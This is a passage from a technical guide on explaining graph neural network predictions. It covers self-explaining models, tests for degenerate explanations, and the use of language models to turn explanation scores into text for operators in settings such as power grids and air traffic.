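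The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about 12% to 43%. But the symmetry behind it is common. In the Mutagenicity dataset, 93% of the molecules have some interchangeable parts. A chemist who sees only one nitro group marked might redesign the molecule without that group but leave an identical one in place.

The order of the edges in a file can determine which group of edges an explanation reports. Xu and colleagues found that reordering the file changed the reported edges for up to 10.6% of symmetric graphs. If nobody reorders the file, the explanation is the same every time, so repeatability does not prove that it is the only good one.

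GNNExplainer can also give different scores to parts of the input that the network does not distinguish. In one molecule, it scored two equivalent groups at 3.5 and 1.2, although the network's outputs for the two were identical.

Xu and colleagues recommend showing all the interchangeable edges or none of them. On MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, this added an average of 0.43 edges to each explanation and took about a tenth of a millisecond. An operator's screen could then show "either of these two groups" instead of one group picked arbitrarily.

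### Discarded edge direction

Many relationships run one way, such as a payment from one account to another or a patient's transfer between wards. Some GNNs, including the standard graph convolutional network, require two-way edges, so developers often add a reverse edge for every original one before training. No explanation method can recover the original direction after this change.

Sun and colleagues measured the effect on artificial graphs in which they had planted the correct explanation. They compared the usual two-way conversion with a method that preserves direction. The scores measure how well each explainer ranked the planted edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

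| Dataset | Explainer | Two-way edges | Direction preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLink-Motif | GNNExplainer | 0.793 | 0.914 |
| DiLink-Motif | PGExplainer | 0.778 | 0.905 |
| DiLink-Base | GNNExplainer | 0.777 | 0.905 |
| DiLink-Base | PGExplainer | 0.769 | 0.895 |
| BA-Shapes, where direction is irrelevant | GNNExplainer | 0.925 | 0.926 |

The conversion happens before training, so each comparison is between two different networks. Part of the improvement may come from one network having learned the task better, rather than from a better explanation.

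The results on real graphs are less clear. Preserving direction raised GNNExplainer's Fid+ from 0.673 to 0.824 on Cora but lowered it from 0.885 to 0.867 on CiteSeer, another citation dataset. These figures are also hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' formula, which defines Fid+ as the rise in confidence when only the explanation remains. Their highest value, 0.989, would mean the network originally gave its answer a probability of at most about 1%.

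The results on artificial graphs are still a good reason to check the preprocessing before choosing an explainer. If a hospital's GNN predicts the spread of an infection from patient transfers, two-way edges hide which ward sent a patient and which received them. An explanation could then mark the right transfer without showing staff which ward the infection came from.

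## Using a model that supplies its own explanation

The London researchers trained their air traffic network first and worked out afterwards which aircraft mattered. A developer who has not yet trained a network can instead build a self-explaining model, which outputs an explanation with every prediction. This avoids relying on a separate method that may describe the network wrongly. But the design restricts what the network can compute, which may make it less accurate. An operator with a finished model would also have to replace or retrain it. The self-explaining models described here are all research tools.

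Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, argue that explaining a finished network has a basic weakness, because the network was trained on whole graphs but the explainer feeds it fragments. Training the explainer for longer can also make the explanations worse. On a dataset of DNA-damaging molecules, PGExplainer and another method, GraphMask, found the right chemical groups within five to ten passes through the data, but their explanations then got much worse even as the training loss kept falling. An engineer who did not already know the right groups would not be able to tell when to stop training.

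### Models that select a subgraph

GSAT, the model that Miao and colleagues propose, randomly drops edges during training and learns which ones it cannot afford to lose:

1. A GNN computes a vector for every node. A small network then turns the two vectors at the ends of each edge into a probability $p_{uv}$.
2. The model keeps each edge with probability $p_{uv}$ and drops it otherwise.
3. The same GNN reads the remaining graph $G_S$ and predicts the answer $Y$.

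Training minimises

$$-\log P(Y \mid G_S) + \beta \sum_{(u,v)} K(p_{uv})$$

averaged over the data and the random draws. The first term rewards correct predictions. The second charges each edge a cost that depends only on its probability $p$:

$$K(p) = (1 - p)\,\log\big((1 - p)/(1 - r)\big) + p\,\log(p/r)$$

This penalty pulls every edge's probability towards a fixed value $r$, usually 0.7, and $\beta$ sets its strength. An edge at 0.7 adds no penalty, while one that the model always keeps adds 0.36 (before multiplying by $\beta$). The model therefore raises an edge's probability to 1 only if losing the edge would harm the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. The edges with the highest probabilities form the explanation.

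An irrelevant edge thus tends to score about 0.7 rather than 0, so a screen that highlighted every edge scoring above 0.5 could mark the entire graph. The predictor also receives many of these irrelevant edges, so its input includes more than the highlighted part.

In Miao and colleagues' tests, GSAT's scores agreed almost perfectly with the known chemical groups (0.996, where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.62 for GNNExplainer. These agreement figures measure plausibility, and the two methods were explaining different networks. GSAT lost little accuracy. With GIN as the underlying network, it scored 96.2% on graphs made from handwritten digits, compared with 95.7% for GIN alone. With another network, PNA, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 57.0% on one artificial dataset but rose on several real ones.

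Miao and colleagues also prove that the ideal solution to their objective contains only the subgraph that determines the answer, not parts that merely correlate with it. The proof assumes that, apart from random noise, each answer corresponds to exactly one subgraph. Toxicity breaks this assumption because either a nitro group or an amine can make a molecule toxic.

### Models that compare the graph with learned patterns

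A prototype network learns typical examples, called prototypes, and bases its prediction on how closely parts of the input resemble them. ProtGNN, for example, uses a GNN to turn subgraphs of the input into vectors and compares these with its prototype vectors. A graph kernel network compares the neighbourhood of each node with small graphs it has learned. In both cases, the explanation has the form "this part of the graph looks like that pattern".

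A high similarity score does not always mean a close match. Many graph kernel networks count the walks that two graphs have in common. Suppose one such network has learned a triangle as a pattern, and all aircraft have the same features. In the sector example, A's neighbourhood is exactly a triangle and shares 36 one-step walks with the pattern. C's neighbourhood has an extra aircraft, D, so it is not a triangle, but it shares 48 walks and scores higher.

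*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* compared self-explaining GNNs with ordinary ones. ProtGNN and the graph kernel network KerGNN correctly classified at least 99% of the graphs in a dataset with planted motifs. But the nodes in their explanations overlapped with the planted motif by only about a third, compared with about half for an ordinary GIN explained by integrated gradients. Many of the learned patterns were redundant, and altering them often had little effect on the explanations of individual predictions, so the models may not have used the patterns as intended. A revised model, XGKN, raised KerGNN's overlap from 0.33 to 0.50. Among other changes, it counts only walks that start at the node in question.

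*Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested prototypes more directly by masking the ones with the most weight. The predictions of ProtGNN and a similar model, PGIB, barely changed. Duplicate prototypes might have compensated, but even then a list of the top prototypes would poorly explain why the model favours a class. The paper reports better results for its own model, GraphOracle, which learns how strongly each class depends on subgraphs taken from the training data.

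### Additive models

An additive model adds up separate terms, each of which a person can read. In the simplest kind, every feature has its own curve, which shows how much each value of that feature adds to the prediction. A graph neural additive network (GNAN) also learns how influence changes with distance. For node $i$ and feature $k$, it computes

$$[h_i]_k = \sum_j \frac{1}{n_{ij}} \, \rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1 + d_{ij}}\right) f_k(x_{jk})$$

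and adds up the results for all features. Here $x_{jk}$ is the value of the feature at node $j$, $f_k$ is that feature's curve, $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between the two nodes, and $\rho$ is the learned distance curve. Dividing by $n_{ij}$, the number of nodes at the same distance from $i$ as $j$, stops a large group of nodes from dominating.

Suppose a change of level counts as 1, and the distance curve is 1 for the aircraft itself, 0.6 at one step and 0.2 at two steps. Aircraft A then gets 1 from its own change of level, nothing from its neighbours B and C, which are flying level, and 0.2 from D, which is changing level two steps away. The total is 1.2, and the calculation has no other terms.

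The drawback is that no term can depend on two features or two aircraft at once. In the original sector network, C's imminent departure cancelled out A's change of level at B. A GNAN could not represent this, because C's departure would contribute the same amount whatever A was doing. If real workload depends on such combinations, the GNAN's prediction will be wrong even though the explanation fully describes how the model reached it.

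*Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to hypergraphs, in which one edge can join any number of nodes. It reports accuracy comparable with leading methods. For predictions about nodes, however, a small attention network sets the weight of each neighbour, so a user can see how much a neighbour counted but not why.

### Interpretable state estimation for power grids

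State estimation means working out the voltages throughout a power grid from incomplete and noisy measurements. *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (Yaniv, Golinski and Goebel, 2026) tested a GNAN on five simulated distribution grids with 15 to 248 buses (connection points). Lines switched on and off during the simulated year, and either 20% or 90% of the measurements were available.

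The model can show an engineer how much each measurement at each bus contributed and how far influence reaches. With 90% of the measurements, influence faded gradually with distance on the 144-bus grid, but on the 248-bus grid, buses beyond the immediate neighbours had almost no influence. An engineer would have reason to question the second result, because the physics of a grid links the voltage at every bus to the power flowing in and out at all the others.

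The GNAN was much less accurate. The table compares its typical error in voltage magnitude (root mean square, lower is better) with those of a graph attention network and a plain neural network that ignores the connections, all using 90% of the measurements.

| Buses | GNAN | Graph attention network | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0045 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 |
| 59 | 0.0014 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
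| 99 | 0.0072 | 0.0003 | 0.0016 |
| 144 | 0.0250 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| 248 | 0.0092 | 0.0032 | 0.0026 |

With 20% of the measurements, the GNAN's error was between 1.1 and 5.8 times that of the attention network. On four of the five grids, the GNAN also did worse with more measurements than with fewer. An estimator that does this has probably not learned the task well, so seeing clearly how it works is of little use to a control room.

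Yaniv and colleagues also let the properties of each line affect the weights. On the largest grid, buses up to 49 steps away then had influence. With 90% of the measurements, errors in voltage magnitude fell on the three largest grids, but errors in voltage angle rose sharply there, for example from 0.86 to 9.21 on the 248-bus grid. The researchers conclude that distant buses can improve estimates. The evidence is mixed, since the original GNAN used distant buses on the 144-bus grid and made its largest magnitude error there.

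They used the GNAN mainly to study how far information needs to travel. A grid company could do the same offline and run a more accurate network in the control room. The GNAN's curves would then describe only the GNAN, so the company would still need another way to explain the network in use.

### Exact attribution with a polynomial network

Software normally approximates the average in integrated gradients by sampling the gradient at many points. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* removes the approximation by changing the network. Its network, PolyGIN, replaces ReLU with

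$$\sigma(z) = z + \theta z^2$$

where $\theta$ is learned, and it avoids any step that divides by a quantity computed from the data. The score is then a polynomial in the input features. Each block of the network can at most double the degree, so after $L$ blocks the degree is at most $2^L$ and that of the gradient at most $2^L - 1$. A classical method, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, integrates such a polynomial exactly from $2^{L-1}$ well-chosen points. A network with three blocks needs only four.

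In a one-block network whose score is the product of two features, feature values of 2 and 3 give a score of 6. With a baseline of zero for both features, a single gradient at the midpoint attributes exactly 3 to each. With a baseline of 1 for both, the attributions are 2 and 3, which add up to the change in score from 1 to 6. Both results are exact, but how the credit is divided depends on the baseline.

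"Exact" therefore means only that the arithmetic is correct, up to rounding error, for one chosen baseline and a straight path from it to the input. The claim applies to node features, not edges, and to the raw score before the network converts it to a probability. The baseline may still be a poor choice, and the result may mean little to a controller.

Depth is another constraint. Some transmission grids may need 13 rounds, and a grid model with 13 blocks to match would require 4,096 points. Repeated squaring can also produce enormous numbers. In the experiments, which used moderate depths, accuracy was competitive and fidelity was higher than with the comparison methods.

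### When the subgraph is a code

Additive models show the terms they add up, but a subgraph-selecting model shows only the subgraph it selects. The network that makes the selection sees the whole graph and is itself unexplained. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) found limitations in both self-explainable models and the measures of their faithfulness. Those measures are not interchangeable, according to Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*.

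*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more serious failure, in which the explanation has nothing to do with the model's reasons. In its example, the task is to say whether a graph contains more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also has one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The selecting part counts the red and blue nodes, then marks the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The predicting part has learned to answer "yes" for violet and "no" for green. The model's answers are always correct, but its explanations are useless because they show only an irrelevant node. The paper calls such explanations degenerate.

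In air traffic, the same thing could happen with two navigation beacons that appear in every sector graph. The model might mark the northern beacon whenever it predicted an overload, and a controller would waste time looking for a problem there.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that for GSAT and four other designs, a solution with degenerate explanations can be as good as any other by the model's own training objective. The proof assumes that the selector makes all-or-nothing choices and that every graph contains suitable nodes. Under these assumptions, training need not rule out degenerate explanations, but the proof does not show that training will produce them.

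Models trained in the ordinary way sometimes gave poor explanations when the settings encouraged small ones. SMGNN, which penalises the size of the subgraph it gives as an explanation, classified about 87% of handwritten digits correctly but often marked the background instead of the digit. GSAT marked the digits themselves, but on molecules it tended to mark single atoms that are little help in identifying the class, rather than whole chemical groups.

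Fidelity− can miss the problem. If the model receives the green node alone, it counts zero red and zero blue nodes, marks green again and repeats its answer, so the explanation looks sufficient. Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation $R$ and tries many different selections from the rest of the graph $G$:

$$EST(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

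Here $f$ is the full model and $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. Removing enough blue nodes changes the answer from "yes" to "no". This would not happen if the violet node were really the reason for the "yes", so the explanation fails the test.

The researchers checked EST by training models to give degenerate explanations, usually with little loss of accuracy. With 50 trials per graph, EST rejected about half of these explanations on the coloured graphs, while some existing tests rejected almost none. More trials raised its rejection rate to about 65%. EST can also reject a good explanation if a reduced graph is too unlike the training data, and it cannot detect irrelevant additions. On a set of sentences, GSAT marked the entire graph every time, and EST rejected none of its explanations.

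### When the explanation changes on a second run

If a subgraph contains the reasons for a model's decision, running the model on that subgraph should produce the same explanation, but often it doesn't. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this inconsistency to message passing. The model scores an edge from the vectors of the nodes at its ends, and weakening other edges changes the messages those nodes receive.

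On data with known answers, the important edges mostly kept their scores, while some unimportant ones changed. Tai and colleagues suggest that the model learns a stable signal for edges necessary to its prediction and for some that it filters out, while the scores of the others depend on their surroundings. The important edges' scores also became unstable when the penalty on explanation size was too strong. In one experiment, accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81% under the strongest penalty. A developer who requires very short explanations can therefore make both the explanation and the prediction worse.

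Their remedy, Self-Denoising, runs the model a second time and lowers the score of any edge that changed:

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0, \; (1 - \eta \, |m_1 - m_2|) \, m_1\big)$$

The edge's scores in the two runs are $m_1$ and $m_2$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that scores 0.95 and then 0.35 drops to 0.38. An edge that scores 0.90 and then 0.85 drops only to 0.86, so it now ranks above the first. The method needs no retraining and adds 4% to 6% to the computation. Tai and colleagues report that it consistently improved explanations.

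The model did not make its prediction from the corrected scores, so a developer should feed them back in and check that the output stays the same. Stability also does not prove that an explanation is true. Azzolin and colleagues' example model marks the green node again when it is run on that node alone, so its explanation is stable even though it is meaningless.

### When to choose a self-explaining model

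A self-explaining model is easiest to adopt before a project starts collecting safety evidence. GSAT can fine-tune an existing network, but the result is a new model, so tests of the old one no longer cover it. If a model is already approved, a post-hoc method has the advantage of leaving every prediction unchanged.

A team should choose a type of model that fits the problem and decide in advance how much accuracy it can give up. It should then compare the self-explaining model with the best ordinary model on the same data, including data from rare and dangerous conditions, because a small average loss of accuracy can hide a large loss in those conditions.

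| Type of model | What the explanation leaves out | Suitable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Subgraph selection | How the model chose the subgraph | Decisions that depend on a local motif, such as a chemical group |
| Prototypes or graph patterns | Why the model counts two graphs as similar | Classes with typical examples that experts recognise |
| Additive | Nothing in a plain GNAN, but the model cannot represent interactions | A few meaningful features whose effects mostly add up |
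| Polynomial | How the layers combine the features | Numerical features with a natural baseline |

When a model explains itself by selecting a subgraph, developers should look for nodes that occur in every graph, such as fixed beacons or a grid's reference bus, and check how often the model selects them. Removing these nodes doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can also encode its answer in larger subgraphs. Developers should therefore run EST on many predictions, including wrong ones, and repeat training with several random seeds, since one run may produce sound explanations and another degenerate ones.

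A grid engineer who can check estimates with a physics-based simulation has little reason to accept a much less accurate model. A controller has no such check on predicted workload, so they may have a better reason to accept a small loss of accuracy if the explanations pass these tests.

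## Writing the explanation in words

An explanation is usually a list of scored edges, a logical rule or the name of a concept, whether it comes from a separate method or from the model itself. Someone has to turn it into a sentence before an operator can act on it. A true explanation can become false at this stage if the wording goes beyond what the scores support.

### From edge scores to a sentence

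In this invented example, a GNN predicts a 0.86 probability that substation 17 will overload within ten minutes, and the system raises an alarm at anything above 0.50. To explain the alarm, an engineer takes each nearby line in turn, replaces its current load with its usual load for that hour, and runs the GNN again. The line's score is the drop in probability.

| Edge | Load now | Usual load | Probability at usual load | Score |
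|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–42 | 94% | 61% | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 17–08 | 72% | 65% | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 42–55 | 58% | 57% | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 17–23 | 40% | 52% | 0.90 | −0.04 |

A poor sentence based on this table would be:

> Edge 17–42 was most important (0.55), because hot weather is raising demand and the ageing line is struggling to cope.

A good explanation is longer, but an operator can use all of it:

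> The model estimates an 86% chance of an overload at Northfield within ten minutes, mainly because the Northfield–Millbrook line is at 94% of its capacity. If the line had been at its usual 61%, the estimate would have been 31% and there would have been no alarm. In tests, about one in seven alarms at this level was false. The model has no data on planned switching.

The poor sentence explains the alarm incorrectly, because the network's inputs do not include the weather or the age of the line. It also describes the grid, whereas the good version describes the model's estimate.

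Turning the table into the good version takes four steps. The first is to replace identifiers with the reader's terms, so node 17 becomes Northfield. The score of 0.55 is removed because an operator could mistake it for a probability. The translation depends on a list that matches the graph's numbering to the control room's names. If the company renumbers the nodes after building a substation and nobody updates the list, the sentence will name the wrong line, and its wording will give no sign of the error.

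The second step is to choose the information this reader needs. An operator with a minute to spare needs to know about the Millbrook line and little else. A developer would want all four scores, including the one for the line to node 23, whose light load counted slightly against the alarm. The wording also has to match the scores. If the three highest had been 0.20, 0.18 and 0.17, "mainly" would have been false, and the explanation should have said that no single line accounted for the alarm.

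The contrast, "this and not that", comes next. Here the contrast is between an alarm and no alarm, and the engineer can state it because the network has been run with the usual load. If the model has more than two possible outputs, the writer has to say which alternative the explanation refers to. For example, the reasons a triage model rated a patient "urgent" rather than "routine" may differ from the reasons it did not choose "immediate".

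The last step is to state the uncertainty. The false-alarm rate covers uncertainty in the prediction, and the sentence about switching covers something the model cannot account for. The explanation can be uncertain too. If a second run of the explanation method marks a different line, the reader should know that.

### Fixed templates and generated text

The simplest way to produce such sentences is to fill in a fixed template, such as "The model estimates a [probability] chance of [event] at [place] within [time], mainly because [line] is at [load] of its capacity." Engineers and operators can approve every word in advance, and the same scores always produce the same sentence. But someone has to anticipate each kind of case, including cases where no line stands out, and templates are poorly suited to describing causes that interact.

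A large language model can handle cases that nobody foresaw, and its text is usually more pleasant to read. Cedro and Martens (2024) argue for this kind of text in *GraphXAIN*. They distinguish a description, which lists the important features and neighbours without context, from a narrative, which links them into a story of cause and effect. They consider descriptions less valuable because research in psychology and communication has found narratives easier to understand and remember. They also note that splitting a narrative tends to change its meaning, whereas the parts of a description still make sense separately.

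In safety-critical uses, it helps if an explanation is easy to split into parts, because a checker can test each part separately. A language model is most likely to add something in the links between the parts, as Cedro and Martens's published example shows.

### The basketball narrative

In one example, a GNN predicts whether a professional basketball player earns more than the median salary. The graph has 400 players with 42 features each, and its edges are Twitter connections. GNNExplainer marked the important features and edges for one player the GNN had classified as high-salary. The language model GPT-4o then received a description of the data, the player's features and connections, the prediction, and GNNExplainer's output. It wrote two fluent paragraphs from this information. The table separates some of the claims in those paragraphs.

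| Claim in the narrative | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Playing as a small forward was among the most significant features | GNNExplainer's feature scores |
| Small forwards have versatile roles and often earn more | Background knowledge |
| The number of games played heavily influenced the model | GNNExplainer's feature scores |
| Playing more games often signals competence and reliability | Background knowledge |
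| The connection with player 62 had a large weight | GNNExplainer's edge scores |
| Links to well-paid players might raise the player's salary status | Background knowledge, combined with the salary labels |

The claims from background knowledge may all be true of basketball, but nothing in GNNExplainer's output supports them as reasons for the prediction. A feature score shows that the player's position affected the prediction, but not whether it raised or lowered it. The network might have learned that small forwards earn less, with other features outweighing this. The neighbours' high salaries are also doubtful as a reason, because salary is what the network has to predict and so was presumably not an input.

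The narrative also includes player 62 in the support for the prediction, yet describes this player's salary as low. A reader who noticed the apparent conflict might ask for an explanation, but the wording makes it easy to miss.

In a survey by Cedro and Martens, machine learning researchers and practitioners found the narratives easier to understand and more convincing, and 95% considered them a valuable addition to GNNExplainer. But Jacovi and Goldberg used their example of the judge to warn about convincing text with unsupported reasons.

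### Giving the language model the network's own numbers

Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *From Nodes to Narratives*, give a general reason why text of this kind can go wrong. If a language model receives only the input and the prediction, someone could replace the GNN with a completely different function that gives the same predictions, and the explanation would stay the same. It therefore cannot depend on how the GNN works. Their method, GSPELL, gives the language model the GNN's internal vectors as well. It works on graphs whose nodes carry text, such as scientific papers or products:

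1. Take the vector that the trained GNN holds for each node just before its final layer.
2. Pass the vector through a small network, the projector, which turns it into five vectors of the kind that the language model uses for words.
3. Build a prompt from ordinary instructions, the GNN's prediction, and the projected vectors of the target node and of the nodes up to two steps away.
4. Ask the language model to summarise each neighbour in a sentence and decide whether it supports the prediction.
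5. Discard any node that the language model has invented. The supporting nodes form the explanatory subgraph.

Neither the GNN nor the language model, Llama 3.1 8B, needs retraining. Only the projector has to learn, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{context}} + (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}$$

The first term is small when a node's projected vectors point in the same direction as the language model's representation of that node's text. The second is small when nodes that are similar in the GNN remain similar after projection. Neither term rewards the projector for showing which neighbours the GNN relied on, and the first pulls the vectors towards the text's meaning. Baghershahi and colleagues acknowledge that the objectives do not target explanation directly. Adding a term for faithfulness did not consistently improve the results.

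In one published example, the GNN classified a product as "Sports & Outdoors". The language model describes a neighbouring product as "possibly a yoga mat or a resistance band", citing its mention of "workout" and "stretching". But the prompt contains only projected vectors for that product, so the language model generated those words from the vectors, and they may not occur in the product's description.

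The table shows how often the GNN kept its prediction when it received only the explanatory subgraph, together with the subgraph's average size.

| Explanation | Cora: prediction kept | Cora: nodes | Amazon: prediction kept | Amazon: nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 96.5% | 17.9 | 94.5% | 5.7 |
| Random half of the neighbourhood | 93.7% | 18.7 | 91.0% | 7.3 |
| Language model given words, not GNN vectors | 94.5% | 3.3 | 86.0% | 4.9 |
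| GSPELL | 86.5% | 2.1 | 91.1% | 4.3 |
| Target node alone | 77.5% | 1.0 | 67.8% | 1.0 |

A random half of the neighbourhood scores nearly as well as GNNExplainer, so a large subgraph can score well without explaining much. GSPELL's subgraphs are much smaller. On Cora, though, its language model preserved more predictions without the GNN's vectors than with them, using subgraphs about one node larger.

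When Baghershahi and colleagues removed the nodes that GSPELL marked as supporting a prediction on Cora, the GNN's accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the same number of random nodes. Removing the nodes marked as opposing the prediction lowered it by 7.8 points. The larger drop may be because there were more of these nodes, but removing nodes that really counted against the predictions should have done little harm. Operators should test GSPELL's "supports" and "opposes" labels before relying on them. The method also takes about 30 to 77 seconds per node, which is too slow for an urgent alarm.

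### Writing the rule as code first

A language model can also write a rule as a short program before anyone puts it into words. People can then run the program and count its errors. *GnnXemplar* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to explain how a GNN classifies nodes in general, rather than one decision. GraphTrail builds such rules from recurring subgraphs, but subgraphs rarely repeat exactly in large graphs with detailed features. GnnXemplar instead starts from representative nodes, called exemplars.

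To find them, every training node lists the five nodes with the most similar GNN vectors among those with the same predicted class. A node that appears on many lists is a good representative. Its representative power is

$$\Pi(v) = \frac{\text{number of nodes that list } v}{\text{number of nodes with the same predicted class as } v}$$

Picking the nodes with the highest values would produce near-duplicates, so the method repeatedly adds the node that covers the most uncovered nodes and stops at 95% coverage. For a given number of exemplars, it is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

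For each exemplar, the method then samples 50 nodes that it represents and 50 that it does not. The language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives a summary of each node: its features, the predicted classes of the nodes around it, and how far their features differ from the exemplar's. It writes a Python function that should return "true" only for the first group. The method runs the function, gives the language model the nodes that the function got wrong, and asks for a revision, until the function is right 95% of the time or has gone through five rounds. The language model then translates the code into a sentence. A node satisfies the rule for a class if the function for at least one of that class's exemplars returns "true".

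Running the code is essential because the language model's advice to itself can be wrong. In one published round, the function accepted only 46% of the nodes it should have accepted and none it should have rejected. The language model still generated advice to raise a "too lenient" threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, which could only have made the function reject more nodes. A reader might have missed the mistake, but the next run would expose it.

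The rules agreed with the GNN on between 78% and 93% of test nodes across eight datasets, while earlier methods that produced a usable rule reached at most 56%. These figures are for the rules as code, and translating a rule into a sentence can lose precision. In the rule for papers on "Rule Learning", one of the two functions accepts a paper if more than 70% of its direct neighbours and more than half of those two steps away belong to the class, but the sentence describes both proportions as "a large majority".

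The translation can also leave an identifier in the text. In a dataset of question-and-answer site users, the published rule for inactive users is that their features closely match "exemplar node 11757" and at least half their direct neighbours are inactive. Readers would have to look up that node to apply the first condition.

The second condition looks wrong, since inactive users in this dataset are mostly connected to active ones. Armgaan and colleagues found that the GNN was wrongly predicting those neighbours to be inactive as well, so the rule accurately described a faulty model. If an editor, human or machine, had corrected the sentence to match the facts, the developers would have lost evidence of the model's error.

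### Describing the features of a class

GRAFT (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) also describes whole classes but focuses on node features, such as the words in a paper. It picks ten varied nodes from each class, scores every feature at each node with integrated gradients, and averages each feature's absolute scores across the nodes. It then gives the top 15 features to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which writes a rule of two or three sentences, checks it against the same list, and revises it if necessary.

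Because GRAFT averages sizes, it discards the signs. A word that counts against a class can rank as high as one that counts for it, and the language model cannot distinguish them.

The ranked lists can expose a network that relies on something it shouldn't. Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of all other nodes, then trained new networks. GRAFT ranked the feature in the top three for that class in all 11 tests, and first in nine. The experiment tested only the lists, not the sentences. A language model asked for the "key themes" of a class might leave out a feature that fits none of them, even though that feature would be the most important one to report.

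Some of the published sentences compare classes. For example, the rule for papers on theory contrasts them with reinforcement learning, "which scores near zero on these terms". The published prompt lists only the features of the class being described, so the language model had no evidence for the comparison unless the accompanying description of the dataset included the scores for other classes. GRAFT can calculate the contrast by subtracting each feature's highest importance for any other class from its importance for the class being described. A prompt that asks for comparisons should include these numbers.

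Retraining the GNN can also change the rule. Two training runs of a graph attention network on the CiteSeer data typically produced top-20 lists with only about four words in common. A written rule should therefore identify the model version it describes.

### Networks whose hidden states are text

*'Hello, World!'* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids translation with a network that works in words throughout. In this Graph Lingual Network (GLN), every node starts with a text, such as a paper's title and abstract. In each round of message passing, a language model reads the node's text and its neighbours' texts and writes a new text for the node. After the last round, a language model makes the prediction from the texts of all the rounds.

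For the paper that introduced the transformer architecture, the first round produced a text about attention in language processing. The second round added computer vision and graph learning, because papers two steps away covered those subjects. Asking the language model to emphasise relevant neighbours, as graph attention does, kept the text closer to the paper's own task. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to check for such patterns on 100 papers, but GPT-4o had also written the texts, so the check is not independent.

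The one advantage of a GLN over the other methods is that its nodes exchange only text, so an investigator can read everything that passed between them. But the texts don't show why the language model kept one fact and dropped another, or whether it added information about a famous paper from its training data. A GLN also explains only its own decisions, not those of a numerical GNN that a grid company already uses. Two rounds on a grid of 500 substations would also take 1,000 calls to a language model for every update.

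Its predictions were only modestly better than those of a language model that saw no neighbours. With GPT-4o-mini, it sorted papers into 40 subjects with 64.0% accuracy, compared with 62.3% when the model saw only each paper's own text. Like the other methods, it is a research tool, and the experiments used data such as citations, web pages and shopping rather than safety alarms.

### What people thought of the texts

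| Method | Raters | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSPELL | Its authors: one for Cora, four for Amazon | Rate explanations of ten predictions from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, alongside GNNExplainer's | Higher than GNNExplainer on seven qualities for Cora and three for Amazon |
| GnnXemplar | 60 people with a background in computing or engineering | Choose between text and subgraph in five pairs | Text preferred in 200 of 300 comparisons |
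| GRAFT | Volunteer graduate students and collaborators | Rate 34 rules from 1 to 5 on up to four qualities | Averages from 4.00 to 4.79 |

The raters were GSPELL's own authors, who were not told which method had produced each explanation. They could probably guess, since GSPELL's subgraphs on Cora had about two nodes and GNNExplainer's had about 18. The two methods' scores differed by at most half a point, and most were close to 3. According to the paper's list of materials, the raters saw the original texts of the nodes in each subgraph. If they did not also see GSPELL's sentences, the ratings do not measure the quality of its writing.

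The GnnXemplar survey is larger and better controlled. The text and the drawing for each explanation had the same content, because the survey left out node features that a drawing cannot show. Overall, 45 of the 60 participants chose text more often. The survey also included one small, simple subgraph to check that people were not choosing text automatically, and the preference shrank in that case, with 36 choosing text and 24 choosing the drawing. However, the survey measured preference, and people can prefer a text they misunderstand.

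GRAFT's raters judged whether each rule correctly described its class, so their ratings measure plausibility. They saw only the five most important features, while the language model had worked from 15, so they could not check everything in the rule. More than 93% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Pairs of raters were within one point of each other 87% of the time, which Sahoo and Mishra take as a sign of consistent judgement. But raters who picked scores at random in the same proportions would both choose a 4 or 5, and so be within one point of each other, about 86% of the time (0.93 × 0.93). Agreement measures that correct for chance were therefore close to zero. Sahoo and Mishra attribute this to the uniformly high quality of the rules, but generous raters would produce the same pattern.

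Mixing in rules written from shuffled features as a control would help to settle the matter, but Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that they did not do this. If those rules also averaged above 4, the ratings would be worthless.

### Checking a text before anyone relies on it

An editor can start by splitting the text into single claims and tracing each one to a node, edge, feature or score that the explanation method marked. The editor should cut any claim that can't be traced, or move it to a separate sentence labelled as background. For example, a chemist may want to know how nitro groups damage DNA, and the text can include this as long as it doesn't present it as something the network computed. In the grid example, the editor would remove the mentions of hot weather and the ageing line.

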